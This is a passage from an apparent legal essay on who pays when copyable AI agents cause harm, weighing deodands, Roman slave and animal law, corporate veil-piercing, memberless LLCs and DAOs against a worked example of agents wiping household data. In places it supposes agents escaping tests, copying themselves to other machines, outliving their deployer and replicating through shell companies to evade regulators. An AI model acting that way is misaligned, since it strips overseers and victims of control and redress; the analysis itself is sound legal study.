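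Most of these cases concern how a company obtained its data, not what the model did. The FTC's 2023 case against Rite Aid is closer to the worked example because the pharmacy chain's face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and the algorithms built with them, and tell outside companies that had received them to do the same.

New York adopted a similar remedy in October 2026, in a law that restricts how chatbots may behave towards children. Gioino (2026), in *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human*, reports that the state can order companies to destroy unlawfully collected data and any AI models trained on it. The attorney general can also seek damages, restitution and penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The state can order a model destroyed only if it was trained on unlawfully collected data, so a similar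 law would not help the households if D had trained its model lawfully but missed a flaw.

Published weights are much harder to delete than closed ones. A deletion order binds the company it names and, in American courts, people who knowingly help that company disobey. S downloaded the file independently, so S is in neither group. The order's wording might describe S's model, since S started from weights trained on the same data, but the state would have to bring a separate case against S and another for every other fork. A popular family of models can have hundreds of thousands of forks.

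D could delete the weights and then download them again from someone else, so a deletion order would also have to forbid D from using them. The state could require D to take the file off its own pages, ask hosting sites to remove their copies and warn known users. These steps would reduce the number of new copies but wouldn't erase those already on private machines. A court should also keep one copy under seal, because the households may need it to prove where the flaw was.

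### Wheel or cart, for weights

If a legislature revived the deodand for AI agents and extended it from deaths to damaged property, the jury in the worked example would have to decide which thing had done the damage.

It might choose a single copy of the weights, which is worth almost nothing, like a deodand of a shilling on the wheel. P could replace the copy within the hour and would have no reason to pay for a human check on deletions.

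Blackstone's rule would take more. It covers whatever was moving and made the harm worse, which suggests the 40 instances, their software tools and the servers they ran on. It would also cover the instances' accounts if that money had paid for the computing time used to do the damage. The other 960 instances were also running, but they added nothing to these losses. They might still stop, because a deployer can serve many instances from one copy of the weights in a server's memory. Seizing that copy would stop every instance that relied on it until P loaded another.

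At the other extreme, the jury might name the weights as a whole and value them at the $50 million that D spent on training. With a one-in-ten chance of an accident, D would be willing to spend up to $5 million on testing to avoid an expected loss of $500,000. Some of that extra testing would benefit other firms that use the same weights. But D might decide not to release a model, much as medieval merchants gave up building ships.

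That figure also measures cost, whereas deodand juries were supposed to assess what a thing was worth. Weights that D has given away would sell for very little, while closed weights of the same quality might sell for more than $50 million. A forfeit based on market value would therefore fall most heavily on developers who could still recall a faulty model, and would reward D for publishing the weights, which makes a recall impossible.

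Neither valuation depends on how much harm the agents did. D would forfeit $50 million whether the agents wiped one laptop or ruined devices in 40 homes. If S's retrained copies did the same damage, and the jury counted only the $5,000 S might have spent on retraining, S would pay a ten-thousandth as much as D.

American courts could prevent the most extreme results. The Supreme Court decided in 1993 that the constitutional ban on excessive fines applies to forfeitures that punish, and in 1998 that such a forfeiture is excessive if grossly disproportionate to the offence. A judge who cut D's $50 million on that ground would be basing the sum on D's conduct. A legislature could reach the same result more easily by fining D for careless testing, without asking a jury to value the weights.

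### Who gets the money

Forfeiture can leave the households worse off than if the state had done nothing. P owns $3 million, and the households have lost $5 million. Assume that P is liable to them, has no other creditors and must satisfy the forfeiture first.

| What P forfeits | The state gets | Left for the households | A household that lost $125,000 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 copies of the weights | Almost nothing | $3 million | $75,000 |
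| The 40 instances' accounts | $80,000 | $2.92 million | $73,000 |
| All 1,000 accounts | $2 million | $1 million | $25,000 |

A larger forfeit gives P more reason to be careful but takes more from the people P harmed. Money D owes the state can also reduce what the households recover from D. If D had $10 million left, it could pay them in full. If it also owed the state $50 million, and the state ranked equally with the households, they would recover about 18 cents on the dollar.

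A legislature can avoid this by requiring that victims be paid first. The US Department of Justice already has discretion to give forfeited property to victims of the crime, much as the Crown could give a deodand to a widow. But discretion protects victims less than a right to the money would, as the Sonning families found. New York's chatbot law is better designed because it lets the attorney general seek restitution as well as the penalty and the destruction of the model.

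Forfeiture to the state makes more sense for the instance that keeps running after P is dissolved. Its account holds at most $2,000, too little to make a lawsuit worth the expense for any household. A government could bring a case against the account without finding an owner, and would probably win by default if nobody claimed the money. The instance could no longer pay for its server once the account was empty.

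## Surrender and the separate fund: Roman rules for slaves, and rules for animals

A deodand went to the Crown, even when the victim's family was poor. Under Roman law, the owner of a slave or animal that had done harm could give the slave or animal to the victim instead of paying. The Romans also had rules for slaves who ran businesses, one of which limited what the master owed to the size of a separate fund. Several scholars want a similar rule for AI agents.

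Roman law classed slaves as things although they were human beings, and these rules served their masters and the people who traded with them. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, work through the comparison in detail but stress that slaves could think and feel, which they say AI systems cannot. They draw on Roman law for experience, not as a blueprint. Deibel (2021), in *Back to (for) the Future*, warns against letting the analogy bring a slavery narrative into modern law. Pagallo (2018), in *Vital, Sophia, and Co.*, reports that others would rather make robots legal persons, partly to avoid "uncomfortable parallels with the past".

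Dropping the Roman vocabulary would answer part of this criticism, since a legislature can require a fund behind each agent without calling the agent a slave. Changing the words would not be enough if AI systems turned out to have feelings.

### Pay or hand over

In Roman law, when a slave committed a wrong such as theft, the victim sued the master, who could either pay the damages or surrender the slave. Lawyers call this noxal surrender, from *noxia*, a Latin word for the offence. Gaius, who describes the rule in his *Institutes of Roman Law*, a second-century AD textbook, thought it unjust for a master to lose more than the slave himself. Buckland, in *The Roman Law of Slavery* (1908, reissued 2010), traces the rule to private vengeance. Victims first agreed to accept money instead of revenge, and later had a right to the money unless the master surrendered the slave.

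A master who knew about the wrong had to pay in full instead of surrendering the slave. The *Digest*, a collection of earlier jurists' writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533, defines such knowledge narrowly. In Scott's (1932) translation, *The Digest or Pandects*, a master "knew" only if he could have prevented the act and didn't. A master who watched from across a river, unable to stop his slave from hurting someone, could still surrender the slave.

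Liability followed the wrongdoer. If a slave stole something and his master then sold him, the buyer had to pay damages or surrender him. If the master freed him instead, the victim could sue the former slave directly. A master who got rid of a slave to escape a lawsuit remained liable, but a master whose slave had run away was not, because he could not produce him.

A developer could try to invoke the rule about runaways if its agents broke out of a test. Its case would be weak if the agents were still running on its own servers, which it could switch off, and stronger if they had copied themselves elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues note that later legal systems treated escaped slaves as partial persons so that courts could hold them responsible. They expect that agents beyond their owners' control will need a similar status.

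### Surrendering a copy

A Roman master had a reason to supervise his slaves because surrendering one meant losing a worker and having to buy another. Deployer P would lose almost nothing by surrendering the 40 instances that wiped data, since it could start 40 more from the same weights. Each household would receive an agent that had just destroyed its files and that anyone could download for free. If the accounts went with the instances, a household that had lost $125,000 would also get $2,000.

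Andrew Katz, a technology lawyer, pointed out in SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008) that a slave's value was unrelated to the harm he had done. In practice, master and victim usually settled on a sum of money. Katz wondered whether someone harmed by a robot might one day have the right to take it. The owner would then lose a physical machine, whereas the owner of a software agent could surrender it and keep a copy.

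When one slave had harmed several people, the first to win a judgment got the slave, and the master owed the others nothing. P, however, could give every victim an identical copy of an agent. P might be reluctant to give up only an instance's memory, if it held customers' secrets, but handing that memory to a stranger would harm the customers.

When **a group of slaves** stole something together without their master's knowledge, he could either surrender all those who took part or pay once what a single free thief would have owed. According to the *Digest* (Scott's translation), the praetor, the magistrate in charge of lawsuits, introduced this choice so that a gang of slaves could not ruin their master. A master who knew about the theft and could have stopped it had to pay separately for each slave.

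This rule is useful for penalties, which could otherwise multiply with every copy. In California's case against OpenAI, penalties for the Hugging Face attack would reach $3.5 million if each of the 700 agents counted as a separate violation, but only $5,000 if they all counted as one thief. The Roman test for choosing between these sums is whether the owner could have prevented the attack, which seems sensible. The rule would help P much less, because the 40 instances damaged separate homes and each household has its own loss.

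Roman law also had a rule for helpers. A slave who captained a ship might have a slave of his own in the crew. If this underslave caused damage, the owner could surrender the underslave alone. But if the captain had ordered the damage or knowingly allowed it, the owner had to answer for the captain's conduct, and surrendering the underslave was not enough. A similar rule for AI agents would attribute a spawned helper's act to the instance that assigned the work, so P could not satisfy a claim by surrendering a newly created helper. P could still satisfy the claim by surrendering the assigning instance, however, and P can replace that instance too.

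Liability is harder to assign when a faulty instance has **two successors**. A slave had one body, so the Romans never had to decide which of two identical successors had committed a theft. Suppose P copies a faulty instance, including its memory, into two new instances, sells one to another firm, Q, keeps the other and deletes the original. If the claim follows neither new instance, P can escape liability by copying. If it follows only one, P will arrange for that to be the one with less money in its account. If it follows both, the household can demand its $125,000 from either P or Q, though it should collect only once.

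Under the closest Roman rule, the victim of a slave with several owners could sue any one of them for the full amount, and that owner could avoid paying only by surrendering the whole slave. This supports letting the household sue either firm, but Q can't surrender the copy that P kept, and Q may not have known about the damage. Before buying an agent, a firm in Q's position would want a public record of claims against it.

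Some of the ancient rules would tempt P to delete the instances. A victim's claim for harm done by an animal ended if the animal died before the case formally began. By analogy, P could delete the 40 instances that night and owe nothing. A master who fraudulently disposed of a slave, however, lost the right to surrender him. A better rule would treat deliberate deletion the same way, which would give P a reason to preserve the instances and their records.

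The rule about knowledge would give P its strongest reason to act. Suppose P learned of the flaw after ten instances had wiped data but let the others continue. It could surrender the ten, but it would owe full damages for the other 30, or $3.75 million, more than it owns. But before the first complaint, P would have no reason to look for flaws, because finding one could only increase what it owed.

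### The slave's fund

Surrender applied to wrongs, but contracts needed different rules. Few people would have sold goods on credit to a slave, because they could not sue him and his master at first had no duty to honour his bargains. The praetors gradually introduced six claims against the master, which Heine and Quintavalla divide into three with unlimited liability and three with limited liability.

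The best-known limited claim concerned the *peculium*, a fund that the master let the slave manage. It legally belonged to the master and could include land, goods or other slaves. Someone who made a contract with the slave could recover up to the value of the fund, even if the master had forbidden the deal. Slaves often used the fund to buy their freedom, which gave them a reason to manage it well.

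Gaius gives an example of how a second limited claim worked. A slave borrows 10,000 sesterces, uses 5,000 to pay one of his master's debts and spends the rest on something else. The master owes 5,000 in full because he benefited from it. He owes the other 5,000 only as far as the fund can cover it.

Before a creditor could collect from the fund, the master deducted whatever the slave owed him. In the worked example, if each instance owed P $1,500 for server time, the households could collect only $20,000 from the 40 accounts instead of $80,000. Under the third limited claim, a master who knew that the slave was trading with the fund instead had to share the trading assets with the other creditors in proportion to what each was owed. On the same figures, the households would get about $79,000.

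The unlimited claims applied when the master had authorised the business. If he told someone to deal with his slave, or put the slave in charge of a ship or shop, he owed any resulting debt in full. Gaius remarks that nobody who could use one of these claims would be foolish enough to bother proving what was in the fund.

P chose its instances' job and put them to work in people's homes, so it most closely resembles a master who appointed a shop manager. If the households had hired P and were suing for breach of contract, a faithful Roman analogy would give them a claim for the full $5 million. Proposals that borrow only the fund, which favoured owners, omit the Roman rule on appointed managers that would apply here.

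A master was liable only for business within the scope of the appointment. Heine and Quintavalla suggest similarly limiting an AI owner's liability to the system's intended tasks, and perhaps shifting liability for anything else to its producer or programmer. P would then want to describe the job narrowly, and could argue that it had asked for help with household paperwork, not file deletion, so developer D should pay. A court could reply that P had given the instances permission to delete files.

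### Digital versions of the fund

Katz proposed a register of software agents in 2008. Each entry would list the agent's owner, the size of its fund and any claims that might arise from its existing deals. An insurer or other financial institution would back the fund. In exchange, the owner would receive limited liability, while the owner of an unregistered agent would probably be strictly liable for everything it did. Katz excluded fraud from the liability limit and would probably also have excluded deaths and injuries caused by dangerous goods.

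The register would solve a problem that Katz noticed in the Roman version, where it was unclear what stopped a master from emptying the fund during a lawsuit or how a trader could know what was in it. P can likewise empty its instances' accounts every evening, but could not do so if a bank held the money and a public register showed the balance.

Pagallo proposed a "digital peculium" in a 2013 book, according to Heine and Quintavalla. Izumo takes up the idea in *Digital Specific Property of Robots* (2018) because he thinks it is too early to make robots legal persons. Pagallo also regards such a fund as separate from legal personhood. The European Union existed for almost two decades before it became a legal person, and an agent could likewise have a fund, an insurance policy or a register entry without being one. Pagallo reports that critics of robot personhood object that people would use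 robots to shield themselves from liability, but a capped fund could shield an owner just as well.

Leibo and colleagues describe the digital peculium as something like an escrow account, which a third party holds until it is clear who should get the money. A regulator could require each agent to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do. This would extend the Roman rule, under which the fund covered a slave's contracts but not his thefts or assaults. The households would need that extension if they had never made a contract with P.

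The households could collect $80,000 if each instance had its own fund, since 40 instances did the damage, but all $2 million if P's whole deployment shared one fund. P would prefer separate funds and could describe each instance as an independent agent to get them, so a register would need a rule that instances doing the same job for the same deployer share a fund.

The Roman rule about benefits could add to this. If each of the 40 instances had sent P $100 a day for 100 days, P would have received $400,000. Heine and Quintavalla think that owners who profit from working closely with an AI system should compensate the people it injures, even when nobody can tell whether the human or the machine was at fault. Applied to P, this could let the households claim the $400,000 wherever P had moved it. It would be a new rule, though, because in Gaius's example the master benefited from the same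 loan the creditor was trying to recover.

Historians disagree about whether limited or unlimited liability came first in Rome. Heine and Quintavalla think either order could make sense. Lawmakers who want owners to experiment may begin with limited liability, while those who worry more about the other parties may begin with full liability. Heine and Quintavalla would let several rules coexist, as the Romans did, and consider limited liability a reasonable place to start for AI. Limited liability would encourage firms like P to try new uses, but the households would bear most of the cost of early mistakes.

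They also doubt that AI systems themselves would respond to any of these incentives. If they are right, the fund has to influence P, and it will do so only if P could lose a lot of money.

### Wild and tame animals

Roman owners could surrender animals as well as slaves. The *Digest* explains that an animal can't do wrong because it lacks reason, but its owner still had to pay for the harm it did or hand it over. When a horse sniffed at a mule and the mule kicked, breaking the leg of the groom leading the horse, the groom could sue the mule's owner. If an animal dropped its load on someone because the driver had overloaded it, the victim had an ordinary claim for careless damage instead. Nobody could sue over harm done by an escaped bear, because its owner stopped owning it when it got away.

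The common law, the judge-made law of England and the United States, took a different approach. *Digital Analogues (Intro)* (Scherer, 2016) gives the example of a farmer's pet, Fang, that kills two of a neighbour's chickens. If Fang is a wolf, the farmer must pay even if Fang has always been tame, because the owner of a dangerous wild animal is strictly liable. If Fang is a Chihuahua, the neighbour generally has to show that the farmer knew this dog had dangerous tendencies. Many American states now have stricter rules for dog bites.

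Courts judge whether a wild animal is dangerous by its species, not by how the individual animal behaves. In 1957 an English judge held a circus liable after one of its elephants, frightened by a dog, knocked down a booth and injured a performer. He thought this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but elephants as a species counted as dangerous.

Scherer suggests that especially risky AI systems, such as autonomous weapons, could count as wild animals, while systems that are harmless or have a proven safety record could count as tame ones. The rules for wild and tame animals would both deal with copies better than surrender does.

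One dog's bite reveals little about the dog next door, but P's 1,000 instances have the same weights and instructions, so if one wipes a household's data, the others may well do so too. Under the rule for tame animals, once P learned of the first incident, it would know of a dangerous tendency in all of them and would be strictly liable for later damage. If the remaining 960 went wrong at the same rate as the first 1,000, they would cause about another $4.8 million in losses, so P would have a strong reason to stop them.

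The warning could also apply to other people. If the cause was in D's weights, any deployer who heard about the incident would have reason to suspect its own copies. Stranger S would know that the parent model was dangerous, although S could argue that retraining had removed the flaw. A public list of incidents would make this fairer if the law presumed that every deployer had read it. Without that presumption, deployers would be better off not finding out about incidents.

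This rule's weakness is that the owner may owe nothing for the first incident. A dog can bite only a few people before its owner finds out, but 40 instances can wipe data in 40 homes within a minute. If P had no earlier warning, the first incident would cost the households $5 million, and they would have to prove negligence or a product defect to recover any of it.

Treating the agents as wild animals would avoid this problem, because P would be strictly liable from the start. Somebody would then have to decide which models were wild. A safety record for D's original weights would be weak evidence about S's 200 altered copies, since a few hours of retraining can remove safeguards. The danger also depends on an agent's tools, and an instance that can't delete files is less dangerous than one that can. A classification should therefore apply to a model with a given set of permissions, and a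 fork should be classified on its own safety record.

The rule that an owner remains liable for a wolf after it escapes suits agents better than the Roman rule for a bear, under which the owner's liability ends when the animal escapes. If owners were no longer liable for an agent once it copied itself to somebody else's machine, they would have little reason to keep it contained.

### What each rule would lead P and D to do

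Suppose all 40 instances wipe data in one night, before P has any warning. As before, a human check on deletions would remove a one-in-ten chance of this. The figures exclude any separate claim for negligence or a defective product, and any other way for the victims to reach P's money.

| Rule | P pays | Most that P would spend on the check |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender of the 40 instances without their accounts | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
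| A separate fund for each instance | $80,000 | $8,000 |
| One fund for the deployment | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Full liability, as for an appointed manager | $3 million of the $5 million it owes | $300,000 |
| Tame animal | Nothing | Nothing |
| Wild animal | $3 million of the $5 million it owes | $300,000 |

If the check cost $100,000, P would pay for it under the shared fund, the manager rule and the wild animal rule.

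D would pay nothing under any of them, because it doesn't own or run the instances. Its position is like the breeder's under the animal rules. It would still have some reason to test its weights if deployers preferred models that counted as tame. But it would also have a reason not to report incidents, since a report might move its model into the wild category or make its customers strictly liable.

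If D kept its weights closed and ran the agents itself, it would be in the master's position. D would still lose almost nothing by surrendering one copy, because it would keep the original. If D surrendered every copy and all rights to the weights, it could lose a model worth $50 million, but the victims would then control a model with a serious flaw and might sell it.

A Roman rule for shipowners would affect deployers who rent agents from such a developer. If a shipowner's own slave stole from a passenger, the shipowner could surrender the slave instead of paying, but he had to pay in full if the thief was a free employee or somebody else's slave. Scott's *Digest* explains that he should have checked the character of the people he took on. By analogy, P would owe full damages for harm by an agent it rented but could surrender one it ran from its own copy of the weights. This would give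 P a reason to choose published weights, which are the hardest to recall.

### A Charter of the Forest for agents

A proposal from December 2026 also starts with animals but covers agents that have no owner. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest*, 2026), Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and colleagues sort AI agents by danger and by domesticity, meaning how closely an agent is tied to an owner. These two scales distinguish a fairly safe, owned Pomeranian from a dangerous, ownerless wolf.

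The model is the Charter of the Forest, an English law of 1217 that regulated the royal hunting forests. Boddy and colleagues explain that the Charter and related laws distinguished dogs from wolves and had a remedy for each. The Charter required some dog owners living in the forests to have three claws cut from each dog's forefoot so that it couldn't chase the king's deer. An owner who didn't paid three shillings, whether or not the dog had chased anything. The closest equivalent for P's instances would be to revoke their file-deletion permission before they did any damage.

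For agents with owners, Boddy and colleagues propose a "digital collar" that shows what the agent can do and who is responsible for it. Others have proposed IDs for agents, and the collar would add information about danger. P's collars would show the households whom to sue, and websites could refuse agents with risky abilities. D is best placed to describe those abilities, so the scheme could give D a reason to test its weights, provided someone checked its answers.

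A dog's collar stays on one dog, but copying an agent's files can also copy its digital collar. S could then run 200 agents that all appeared to belong to P. The issuer would need to keep the secret part of each collar in hardware that an agent can't copy, or check for the same collar being used in two places at once. Each helper that an instance starts would also need its own collar.

Agents without an identifiable principal could incorporate, which would give them a legal identity. To use the open network, an incorporated agent would need assets or insurance to pay for harm it might cause. Boddy and colleagues think wild agents may choose to incorporate to gain access, which they call self-domestication. An agent would make that choice only if its goals required the network and it couldn't easily get online some other way.

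Copies could undermine this arrangement too. One insured, incorporated agent could fetch and send data for hundreds of unregistered copies, which would never need their own access. The access rules would have to make the incorporated agent liable for everything that passed through it, and its insurer would then want to know how many copies it served.

The instance that keeps running after P is dissolved would have no owner to name on its collar. With at most $2,000 in its account, it would struggle to find an insurer once the flaw was public. If networks enforced the rule, the instance would lose its connection and could no longer earn money for its server. The households would receive nothing, but the instance would stop when its money ran out.

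## Corporate personhood and how software might obtain it

Boddy and colleagues would let an agent without an owner incorporate, so that it had its own money to pay victims. But companies also protect their owners from liability, so the people now responsible for an agent might use its company to avoid paying.

### What a company is in law

Because a company is a legal person, its property is separate from that of its shareholders. In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), a London boot manufacturer had transferred his business to a company in which he owned 20,001 of the 20,007 shares and his family owned the other six. When the company failed, its liquidator tried to make him pay its debts. The House of Lords ruled that the debts belonged to the company alone.

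Lawmakers accept limited liability because it encourages people to invest. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, notes that a company usually has to warn others of this by putting a label such as "Ltd" or "LLC" in its name. A supplier who sees the label can ask for payment in advance, but someone whose data an agent wipes may never have dealt with the company.

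A company owes the same debts even after all its shareholders, managers and staff have changed. This would be useful for agents, which can also change piece by piece, because a court that holds the deploying company liable doesn't have to decide whether the agent is still the same one.

A company can't act by itself, so the law attributes other people's acts to it. Courts hold it liable for its employees' wrongs and often treat its senior managers' knowledge and intentions as its own. These rules work less well for a company that consists entirely of software, because it has no employee whose wrong a court could attribute to it. A court could ask whether the company took reasonable care, but every decision it examined would be the software's. Strict liability would avoid this difficulty.

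### Two taxis to a company

Sometimes a court "pierces the veil" and makes the owners pay a company's debts. The best-known American case on splitting a business into small companies is *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, which New York's highest court decided in 1966. John Walkovszky had been run over by a taxi belonging to a company that owned two taxis and little else. The company carried only the $10,000 of insurance the law required. William Carlton held shares in ten such companies, and Walkovszky claimed they operated as a single business.

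The majority said that if the ten companies were fragments of one business, a victim might be able to collect from the whole business, not just the company that owned the taxi. To collect from Carlton personally, however, Walkovszky had to show that Carlton treated the companies' affairs as his own, for instance by moving money in and out of them to suit himself. Walkovszky hadn't alleged this clearly enough in his complaint. The majority added that if $10,000 of insurance was too little, the legislature should raise the minimum. Judge Keating dissented because he thought the owners had deliberately given the companies too little money to pay for accidents that were certain to happen. Walkovszky then rewrote the complaint, and in 1968 the courts allowed it to proceed.

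Veil piercing is hard to predict. In a 1991 study of about 1,600 American decisions, Robert Thompson found that courts pierced the veil in roughly 40 percent of them. They did so less often for victims of accidents and other wrongs than for people who had made contracts with the company, even though the people with contracts could have protected themselves.

P could organise its 1,000 instances like the taxis, or like ships held in one-ship companies. Suppose that whichever company runs the faulty instances is liable for the $5 million loss, that there are no other creditors, and that the households have no claim against developer D.

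| How P organises the fleet | What the court does | Households collect | A household that lost $125,000 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| P runs every instance itself | Holds P liable | $3 million | $75,000 |
| One subsidiary runs the fleet | Respects the subsidiary | $2 million | $50,000 |
| One subsidiary per instance | Respects all 1,000 | $80,000 | $2,000 |
| One subsidiary per instance | Treats the 1,000 as one business | $2 million | $50,000 |
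| One subsidiary per instance | Also makes P pay | $3 million | $75,000 |

If the court pierced P's own veil as well, P's shareholders would owe the remaining $2 million.

P's subsidiaries would look much more like fragments of one business than Carlton's did, because they would have the same instructions and weights and probably no staff of their own. P could make piercing harder by keeping separate accounts and records for each company, which software can do much more easily than a taxi owner can.

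The households may not need to pierce the corporate veil, because limited liability doesn't protect people from claims over their own carelessness. If P wrote the instructions for all 1,000 instances and carelessly left out a human check on deletions, the households could sue P directly. Splitting the fleet therefore protects P best when it was careful, or when it only invested in the fleet and left others to run it. The victim of a taxi accident can also sue the driver, although few drivers could pay a large claim. The households could not sue an instance, because it is not a legal person.

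Insurance would help the households more than most of these arguments would. If the law required $125,000 of cover for each instance, the 40 policies would total $5 million, however many companies P formed. A household with an above-average loss would still not recover all of it.

### Companies that continue or divide

P's shareholders could also dissolve it and start another company with the same agents. A firm that buys another's assets doesn't normally take on the seller's debts, but American courts make exceptions. The buyer is liable if it agreed to be, if the sale was a fraud on creditors, if the two firms merged in substance, or if the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller. To find a mere continuation, courts usually look for the same owners and managers. If P's shareholders formed a new company, gave it the old agents' memories and customers, and dissolved P, the households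 would have a good case against the new company.

S would not be liable as P's successor, even though both use weights that came from D, because S bought nothing from P and has different owners.

California and a few other states have gone further for defective products. In *Ray v. Alad Corporation* (1977), a man fell from a faulty ladder after its maker had sold its business and dissolved. The California Supreme Court held the buyer liable because it had continued to make the same ladders under the same name, even though its owners were different. It did so partly because the sale had left the man with no useful claim against the original maker. A similar rule would apply to a firm that bought P's business and kept selling the same service with the same agents. Most states have rejected the *Ray* rule.

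Creditors can often recover property that an insolvent debtor gave away, but copying makes this remedy less useful. If P gives a new company $2 million, a court can order the company to return it. But if P copies its agents into the new company, it keeps the originals and so has not given anything away. The new company can start work with everything the agents have learned, while the households can claim only against P, which no longer has any customers.

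**Division** is the closest thing in company law to a fork. Texas law has long let a company divide into two or more companies under a plan that assigns each asset and debt to one of them. Johnson & Johnson used this law to divide its consumer business in two in October 2021, when it faced tens of thousands of claims that its talcum powder had caused cancer. One company received the brands, and the other received the talc claims and filed for bankruptcy within days. In January 2023 a federal appeals court dismissed the bankruptcy because Johnson & Johnson had promised the second company so much money that the company was not in financial distress. Courts later rejected two further bankruptcy attempts.

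European Union law on dividing public companies gives creditors more protection. If the company that receives a debt can't pay it, the other companies formed in the division are liable too, though a member state may limit each one's liability to the net assets it received. If the division plan doesn't make clear which company owes a debt, they are all liable for it. Suppose P divided after the accident, putting the $5 million debt and $500,000 in one company and the other $2.5 million in a second. The households could collect $500,000 from the first and $2.5 million from the second, the same $3 million as before the division.

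This rule would also help when a faulty instance has two successors, one that P keeps and one that P sells. If the account held $2,000 and each successor took half, the household could claim up to $1,000 from each. But the analogy is imperfect, because a company that splits must divide its money and machines, whereas a fork leaves each side with a complete set of weights. A limit based on the assets each side received would include the money but leave out the agent's ability to earn more.

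### A company with no members

In the United States, software may be able to get the benefits of a company without any change in the law. A limited liability company (LLC) has members instead of shareholders, and they can settle most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggests that an LLC with no members would suit software that does business on its own account. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, quotes a summary of the steps:

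1. One person forms an LLC and files the papers with the state.
2. That person enters into an operating agreement for it.
3. The agreement says that the LLC will do whatever a particular autonomous system decides.
4. The person withdraws, leaving the LLC without members.

Bayern's example is a business that runs a Bitcoin vending machine. The software would control a legal person without being one itself, and could use that legal person to own property and make contracts. The software could also form more companies and put other software in charge of them.

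The fourth step is the most doubtful. A uniform act that many states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member, so Bayern's argument works only if the operating agreement can override that rule. Chesterman calls this reading "somewhat tortured" but accepts that it shows how legal personality might adapt. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Bayern, Burri and colleagues looked for equivalents elsewhere, including a memberless company under German law and autonomously operated entities under Swiss law. Ordinary corporations are less suitable because most countries require human directors, as Chesterman notes. A Hong Kong investment firm announced in 2014 that it had put a program called Vital on its board, but the appointment had no effect under Hong Kong law. A partner later conceded that the firm treated the program only as an observer.

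If P had put one instance in charge of a memberless LLC, the households could find the LLC more easily than they could find the instance that outlives P in the worked example. American LLCs must name someone in the state who accepts legal papers, and the account would belong to a legal person that the households could sue. They would still get no more than $2,000, because nobody would have received profits that they could recover and there would be no owner whom a court could hold liable by piercing the corporate veil.

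Lynn LoPucki of UCLA considers such companies dangerous. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) argues that governments, particularly in the United States, can't find out who controls the companies they register, and so can't tell which ones have no human in control. In 2021 Congress required many companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies. States also compete to attract registrations, and a company can easily move. LoPucki concludes that it is virtually impossible for any one government to regulate control by algorithms.

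Replication is the part of the warning that matters most for copyable agents. In passages Yampolskiy quotes, LoPucki explains that an online business can replicate by forming a new company and copying the algorithm into it. In some places this takes an hour and costs as little as $70. At that price, P could put each of its 1,000 instances in a separate company for $70,000. A company could also copy itself abroad and then dissolve the original. If it had copies in three jurisdictions, orders revoking one company's registration and seizing another's assets would leave the third unaffected.

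LoPucki also expects people to use these companies to avoid liability. The founder could set a general goal, such as maximising returns, and give up control at launch. Yampolskiy adds that one company could create another to do something illegal and then cease to exist. These schemes would often fail to protect the founder, because choosing to release a dangerous agent can itself be careless. They would offer more protection against claims that depend on the founder owning or controlling the agent when it did the damage.

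The mere-continuation rule would not apply to a memberless company that copied itself, at least if courts required common owners, because neither company would have owners. A court could instead borrow the test that Leibo and colleagues suggest for registered agents, which looks at memory and cryptographic keys. But that test would also fail here if the copy were started afresh from published weights, without the old memory or keys.

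Some states have statutes for blockchain companies. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that makes decisions through programs on a blockchain, typically by letting people vote with digital tokens. Wyoming allowed DAOs to register as LLCs in 2021, and Tennessee passed a similar law in 2022. In both states the members can leave management to the programs. Wyoming requires the company to publish an identifier for those programs and to be able to change them, which would exclude a company run entirely by unchangeable code such as Tornado Cash's. Wyoming also dissolves a DAO that takes no action for a year. In 2024 it added a nonprofit form for groups with at least 100 members.

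An AI agent could run such a company for its members, but the statutes are written for companies that have members. The published identifier would be less informative for an agent than for a blockchain program, which anyone can read. A file's digital fingerprint would show which weights the company used, but not what they might do. P would also have to update the entry every time it retrained the weights.

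### Groups that never registered

Many DAOs never registered as legal entities, and some of their founders hoped this would leave nobody to sue, but American courts have not been sympathetic. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a financial regulator, sued Ooki DAO for running an unlawful trading platform. The platform's founders had transferred control from their company to the holders of a digital token. The court let the regulator deliver the legal papers through the DAO's online help chat and discussion forum. It treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a kind of group that can be sued under California law. Nobody came to court to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

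Lido DAO pools users' cryptocurrency to earn rewards. An investor who had lost money on its tokens sued it, and in November 2024 a federal judge in California held that Lido could plausibly be a general partnership and that three investment firms could plausibly be partners in it. A general partnership needs no registration. It exists whenever two or more persons carry on a business for profit as co-owners, whether or not they meant to form one, and each partner is personally liable for all its debts. The ruling came early in the case and only allowed the claim to go ahead.

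Partnerships and unincorporated associations consist of persons, and an instance isn't one, so a swarm of instances can't form either, though its members may divide up work, follow common rules and pursue one aim. P's 1,000 instances can't be partners with each other, and neither could the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, all of which ran for OpenAI. But if P and another deployer pooled their instances and shared the profits, the two firms might be partners, and each would then be liable for all of the partnership's debts.

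Incorporating the instances could change this, because companies count as persons and can be partners. If 1,000 memberless LLCs controlled by agents pooled their earnings in a common business, a court could find that they were partners. A household harmed by one could then collect from all of them, up to $2 million. P's subsidiaries would be less likely to form a partnership, since each would pay its profits to P and own no part of the others' business.

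A court might also adapt the rules for groups whose members are not persons. Bayern has argued in the *William & Mary Law Review* that the common law of implied organisations suits loose, fast-changing groups better than the statutory forms do, and could give them useful legal powers as well as duties. For a swarm, the court would still have to decide which instances belonged to it and whose money they held, whereas in the DAO cases courts could look for humans or firms that owned tokens.

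### The dispute over electronic persons

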